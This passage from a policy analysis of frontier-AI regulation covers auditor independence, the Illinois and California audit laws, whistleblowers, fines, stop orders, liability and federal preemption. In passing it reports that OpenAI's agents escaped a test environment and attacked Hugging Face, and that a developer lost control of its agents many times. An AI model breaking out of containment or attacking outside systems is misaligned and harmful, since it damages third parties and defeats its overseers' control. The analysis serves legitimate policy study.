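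Most of the other evaluators are small nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that it is still unclear who will pay for their work (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A fee on every large developer, paid into a common fund, would pay for it without making any evaluator depend on one company.

### Arthur Andersen and the reforms of 2002

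Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding large debts in partnerships it kept off its accounts, and Andersen approved those accounts. After Enron collapsed in December 2001, it emerged that Andersen's staff had destroyed thousands of documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients.

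The risk to Andersen's reputation did not protect investors. The partners in charge of a large client gained from keeping that client, while a scandal would hurt the whole firm, and probably only years later.

In July 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, to choose the auditor. The partner leading an audit must hand it over after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a top financial job at the client, the audit firm generally can't audit that client for a year. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can penalise them.

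Congress left companies paying their own auditors, but its reforms seem to have helped. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the new board began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Inspecting auditors may therefore achieve some of what Gujarat achieved by assigning them.

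### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work. The makers know their designs best, and the agency could not hire enough engineers to check everything itself.

For the 737 MAX, Boeing wrote software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. False sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

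*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had failed. It also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

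American airlines had become extremely safe under the same system of delegation, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. But the FAA could refuse a certificate, a power most of the AI laws don't give regulators, and it couldn't use that power well because it didn't know what had changed. AI developers can also change a model or its safeguards late, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

### The new audit laws

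Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns about both, according to the local news site Rewind 93.5.

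The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must get unredacted copies of all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The law does not specifically mention interviewing staff or testing the model, so a developer might argue that the auditor is entitled only to documents. The developer can make the auditor read the materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking for security reasons.

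The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the company's own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with "appropriate redactions". The state also gets the redacted copy. If the state asks for access to the report, the developer may still withhold what it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets or security. An Illinois official may therefore have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important passage.

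The Illinois rules on independence are closer to the old Gujarat system than to the reformed one:

| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after it | American company accounts since 2002 | Illinois AI audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | A committee of independent directors | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A common fund | The company | The developer, but not according to the result |
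| Who checks the auditor's work | Rarely anyone | Independent teams | A national oversight board | The law names nobody |

The law forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It is unclear whether a separate consulting contract, like Andersen's with Enron, counts as such an interest.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities law, under which the state requires honest disclosure and leaves buyers to judge the product. The comparison describes the law well, but most potential victims of an AI catastrophe aren't buyers.

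California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. One is SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney wrote and his office calls "landmark" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", and to convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies to identify standards. This could be the start of a standards board. But the full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to use one of these organizations, and a developer that does can pay it directly at market rates.

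An earlier version of the bill was closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. Private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. A certified developer sued for harm would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers strong reasons both to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but need not accept it as proof of care.

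The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling the audits it covers. A registered auditor can't negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would also have banned taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers dropped that ban. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job soon afterwards. The agency can remove dishonest auditors from the register, which the Illinois law doesn't allow.

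OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three laws, according to MLex (2026). Congress could still override Illinois's audit requirement. The federal FRONTIER Act, as it stood in September, would have displaced state rules on third-party auditing, though its sponsor has since been revising that part.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

Auditors often learn where to look from someone inside the company. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who the bill protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Illinois uses the same narrow definition of who is protected, but its law preserves other employees' rights under the state's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 315.

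Neither the Illinois nor the California AI law clearly protects an employee who talks to an evaluator. The Illinois law lists where an employee may take concerns: the state's emergency agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. California's list is much the same. Neither list includes an outside auditor, even though Illinois requires one.

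In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

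Outsiders can't tell which side is right, and a company needs rules about confidential information. But staff who have seen colleagues dismissed may say very little in an interview, however much access the contract gives the auditor. Illinois could reduce their fear of dismissal by adding the auditor to its list before the first audits begin in 2028.

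## Penalties, the power to stop a release, and the costs of regulation

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer broke its own safety framework to release a model a week sooner. That finding will discourage the next breach only if the developer loses more from the breach than it gained.

### When a fine is large enough

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out a rule of deterrence. A firm that cares only about money will break a law if its gain is greater than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the gain is 100 and the chance is one in four, the fine has to be more than 400 to deter the firm.

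In May 2026 Anthropic put its annual revenue run rate at over $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If a new model brings in a fifth of that, and any sales the company misses by waiting are lost for good, releasing the model a week early would gain the company roughly $180 million.

The penalties in California's SB 53 are too small to outweigh a gain of that size. They depend on how severe the violation is but never exceed $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Even if the state caught every violation, the developer would come out about $179 million ahead. The $10 million maximum in an earlier draft would have changed little. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the vetoed SB 1047's 10 percent penalty would also have been smaller than the gain. Only its 30 percent penalty for repeat violations would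 have exceeded it.

European fines can be much larger. The AI Act's maximum of 3 percent applies to worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year", according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The choice of year greatly affects the maximum fine for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its revenue for that full year must have been lower.

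| Largest possible penalty | Amount | Chance of paying needed to cancel a $180 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not enough even if certain |
| SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion of computing | $100 million | Not enough even if certain |
| SB 1047, later violation, same model cost | $300 million | 60 percent |
| EU, turnover of $9 billion | $270 million | 67 percent |
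| EU, turnover of $47 billion | $1.41 billion | 13 percent |

A 50% chance of a European fine would deter the company at the higher turnover, where the expected fine is about $705 million, but not at the lower turnover, where it is at most $135 million.

Article 101 leaves open whether the "preceding" year is the one before the breach or the one before the Commission's decision. In competition cases, EU courts have generally read similar wording as the year before the decision. If they do the same here, a decision in 2027 would use revenue from 2026, and a longer investigation would raise the maximum fine for a growing company.

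The $180 million estimate may be too high, because revenue isn't profit and many customers would buy the model a week later anyway. It may also be too low, because a company that releases first may keep some customers for years. The European figures are maximum fines, and the Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently and keep the fine in proportion to the breach. Even with these corrections, SB 53's cap is too low to outweigh the gain from releasing a week early. For the cap to do so, that week would have to be worth less than $1 million, or about eleven minutes of Anthropic's total revenue.

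Becker's rule suggests a cheap policy of imposing very large fines and catching few offenders. This stops working when the harm is greater than everything the firm owns, since no fine can take more than that. Fines are also poorly suited to catastrophes because they come after the harm.

### Drug approval as a model for AI

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug in the United States. It has to send the agency its plans before it tests the drug on people, and it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. It then runs trials, usually in three phases, and submits the results with its application for approval. The agency aims to decide on an ordinary application within ten months of accepting it, or within six months for a drug that promises a major improvement.

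The best-known success of this system was keeping thalidomide off the US market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies around the world. Few were American, because in 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the maker for better evidence and never approved the drug. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law by requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

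The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers blame part of the fall on slower scientific progress. Still, a reviewer has a personal reason to be too slow, because the victims of a bad drug appear on television, while people who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify.

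Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more staff, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the faster reviews, and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe. An approval system can therefore do a lot of harm because it is underfunded.

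A ten-month review would not suit AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so Opus 5 would have been out of date long before an agency approved it. A drug also stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing their models and safeguards. Drug trials measure definite outcomes, such as survival, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will escape control.

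Requiring permission to begin trials may be the part of drug regulation that fits AI best. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so requiring a licence to release the model would have come too late to prevent the attack. If OpenAI had needed permission to run hacking tests with the filters off, an outside reviewer would have had a reason to examine the isolated environment first. The reviewer might have missed the weakness too, but inspecting a test environment is a much smaller job than judging whether a model is safe.

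### Who can stop a model today

The EU comes closest to a general power to take a model off the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers in them legally binding.

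The fine might not be enough to make a developer comply. On the assumptions used above, the new model earns about $26 million a day worldwide. If a quarter of that came from Europe, a company that ignored a recall would take in more there in about seven months than the largest possible fine. But the Commission could presumably fine it again, and few companies would want such a fight with a government. For models on sale before August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

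China requires companies to complete a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. The assessment deals largely with political content, so the requirement is stronger evidence that governments can hold back releases than that they can judge catastrophic risk.

The United States has no licensing system for frontier models, but in June 2026 the government showed that it could restrict one quickly. On 12 June it used an export-control directive to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who are not American citizens, CSIS reports. Because export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, they offer much less protection against a model that an American could misuse, or one that is dangerous on its own inside an American company.

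State legislatures have moved away from such powers. The newer bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. California has asked a court to order changes at OpenAI, but courts act only after somebody brings a case, and usually slowly.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic's draft law would instead require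 the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first, which would protect the developer better but take longer.

The bill covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could intervene during a test. But its threshold for a catastrophic risk is about the same as SB 53's, and the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have reached it. The bill would also make this power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which might rule out using export controls for the same purpose.

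Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. This is less than the $26 million a day in the example, so much of the deterrence would have to come from the criminal penalties for wilful violations, since executives can't treat the risk of prison as a business expense.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles a licence but isn't one, since the statement gives the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not evidence that its models are safe. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day.

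### Making developers pay for the harm

A government could leave developers free to release what they like and make them pay for any damage. Such liability has an advantage over detailed rules, because the developer knows its model best and can choose the cheapest way to make it safer. It also covers dangers that no legislator thought of. If the law made developers strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they had been, victims would not have to prove carelessness.

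Liability gives too little protection against the largest harms. Suppose a precaution costs $300 million and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. It prevents $1 billion of harm on average, so the public would want the developer to take it. But if the developer would be bankrupt after paying $100 billion, the precaution saves it only $100 million on average, and a firm that cared only about money would skip it.

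Victims must also prove that a particular model caused their loss. This was easy for Hugging Face once OpenAI had traced the attack, but could be nearly impossible for someone hurt by a weapon whose maker had consulted several chatbots. The developer would also argue that the criminal was to blame.

Compulsory insurance deals with part of the bankruptcy problem. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute to a common pool, which brings total cover to about $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar pool for AI would give OpenAI and Anthropic a financial interest in each other's security.

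An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can also demand inspections and charge careless clients more. But it has to estimate the odds of an accident, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to base an estimate on. Steamboat insurers responded to frequent boiler explosions by refusing to cover them. If AI insurers did the same, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on frontier development. If the law set the required cover low enough for insurers to offer it, most of the damage from a catastrophe would be uninsured. Insurance therefore seems best suited to harms such as break-ins, which are frequent enough to price and small enough for insurers to pay for.

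The White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, which first met in late October, is considering whether current liability laws can hold AI companies to account, according to Baker Botts. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for new liability rules and for government power to halt catastrophically risky models, Lau and colleagues report.

### What a regulator would need

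A regulator needs to be able to tell which releases to stop if it is to use the power to stop them well. The EU has gone furthest in giving its officials legal access to models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. According to the law firm CMS, the draft rules would have let the Commission demand source code, model weights and access to the computers that run a model.

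A regulator needs expert staff to make use of this kind of access. Even after its latest hiring, the AI Office will have at most about 80 people working on safety, and they supervise several companies that each employ thousands. To test a model from its weights, the office would also need a lot of computing power and a building secure against spies, since copies of every leading model would be an attractive target. It could instead run its tests on the developers' machines, but it would then have to trust the developers not to interfere.

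Britain and the United States have testing institutes that rely on companies' cooperation and cannot order a company to delay a model. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Congress gave its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about $10 million for the 2026 budget year, roughly Anthropic's revenue every two hours. The American centre has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS.

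Money would solve some of these problems. Ordinary American civil servants earn at most about $200,000 a year, and a senior AI researcher can earn many times that. Congress already lets its banking and securities regulators pay more than the normal scale, and it could do the same for an AI regulator. It could also charge the industry fees, as it does for drug reviews. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of the register. Anthropic's revenue is running at $47 billion a year, so a broader fee of 0.1 percent would raise $47 million a year from that company alone, nearly five times the American centre's budget.

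Dividing AI regulation among agencies can waste the staff available. At a panel on 1 December, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, questioned whether existing federal agencies had the expertise and coordination to regulate AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act would put one Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of rules, incident reports and the licensing of outside assessors. This would help with coordination, but the official would start with no experienced staff and have only 180 days to write the first rules.

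### The case against stronger regulation

Regulators risk writing rules too early, because nobody knows how to measure whether a frontier model is acceptably safe. The FRONTIER Act would have outside assessors ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but no one can calculate either with any confidence. An official could therefore use the standard to approve or block almost any model. Blocking a model would deprive people of its help with medicine, software and much else, and those losses would be as hard to see as the losses from drug delays. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure.

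Incomplete knowledge of AI safety is a good reason to avoid fixed tests in a statute and to start with powers that expire, but it is a weaker reason to give officials no power at all. Officials don't need a complete theory of AI safety to see that a company has lost control of its agents dozens of times and to order it to stop a particular kind of test. Waiting for better knowledge is also risky, because that knowledge might come from a disaster.

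Regulation can protect the largest firms, because compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A safety department costing $20 million a year takes 0.04 percent of a $47 billion revenue, but 4 percent of a $500 million one. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market among those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic both support new AI rules, which makes it reasonable to suspect that large AI firms want this protection. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat", according to the law firm Baker Botts.

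High spending thresholds spare small firms much of this burden. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties begin only when a developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and the heaviest at $10 billion. The bill's sponsors say this lets smaller innovators keep building instead of dealing with red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). But a law that spares small firms these duties can't fully protect the public from them, because a small company could build something dangerous cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

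Regulators tend to adopt the views of the industry they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture, because they depend on it for information and many hope to work in it later. The problem would be severe in AI, where the companies hold most of the expertise and pay far better. A president who could block a model's release might also use that power against a company whose politics he disliked, or treat leniently one that had done him favours.

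The fear of industry influence applies at least as much to the present arrangement, in which companies write their own frameworks. The risk of political abuse is the more serious objection to stop orders, and it explains several features of the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, defend them at a hearing, state what the company must do to have the order lifted and report the order to Congress. These checks would make a baseless order hard to sustain. They would do less to prevent favouritism, because if the Secretary chose not to issue an order against a favoured company, the people it harmed would have no decision to appeal.

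A developer can move its researchers and rent computers in another country to escape regulation, much as Uber took its test cars to Arizona. Companies can also keep products out of a market with strict rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

A company gains little by moving abroad if the rule depends on where it sells. The European Act applies to American developers because they offer models in Europe, and few would give up a market of that size. Relocation is a stronger objection to controls on training and testing, which can take place anywhere. A country could refuse to let a company sell a model trained under unsafe conditions elsewhere, but its inspectors would have trouble finding out what those conditions were.

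If American developers have to wait to release their models and Chinese developers don't, a rival government that cares less about safety might end up controlling the most powerful systems. A lead in AI could also matter in war. On this view, a rule that makes each American model a little safer could still make the world more dangerous, and no domestic regulator would be responsible for weighing that risk.

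How much of its lead a country would lose under a rule depends on the rule's design. If a review takes 30 days and the developer trains its next model in the meantime, every release comes 30 days late, but the delays don't add up. After eight models, the country is still only 30 days behind where it would have been. An order to stop training or internal use would set the country back further, because developers use each model to help build the next.

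Chip exports also affect the American lead in AI. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model in question, the H200. Still, a government willing to approve those sales can't easily claim that the lead is too small to allow a month's safety review. Competition with China is a strong argument against long, unilateral halts in training, but a much weaker one against brief reviews or inspections of a test environment.

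### Congress and the attempt to override state laws

By December 2026 Congress had passed neither a frontier safety law nor a ban on state ones. The closest it came to a ban was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December 2025 a Trump administration executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

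In July 2026 the FTC also sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to do this, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. EPIC's general point is strong, since an executive order can direct federal officials but can't repeal a state law.

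The administration has had some success without a court ruling. In May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53. A House committee approved it without dissent, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

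Companies fairly complain that they could face up to fifty different state laws. Schruers said at the December panel that states may define AI products differently, and that small firms might leave states where compliance is too hard. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a few laws for the largest developers. SB 53 already reduces one kind of duplication, because California can accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

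The main federal proposal has changed twice in six months. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. More than 200 state legislators wrote to oppose the restriction. Fiefia said in December that three years is a very long time in AI.

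In July the two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, points out that an employee could report an incident through the new federal channel and then lose their job for it.

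On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. In some cases it would be easy to tell which law is stricter. The July text gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, so it would override California's 15-day deadline. Other cases would end up in court, for instance if one law required more frequent audits and another required auditors to be more independent.

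Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The House sent the July bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to introduce it again.

By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but not to overcome a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes, or a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law that leaves strict state rules in place therefore needs some Republican support and probably Trump's signature. Fiefia and Butler doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but wasn't sure how comprehensive a law would be.

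OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. After the Hugging Face attack, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These changes would address a gap in the law, whose incident rules did not cover the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. Engadget's account mentions no increase in the $1 million penalty and no power to halt a test. Without either, a developer that neglected the new monitoring would still risk very little. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might have prevented California from adding such a duty, but Trahan's new version would probably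 allow it.
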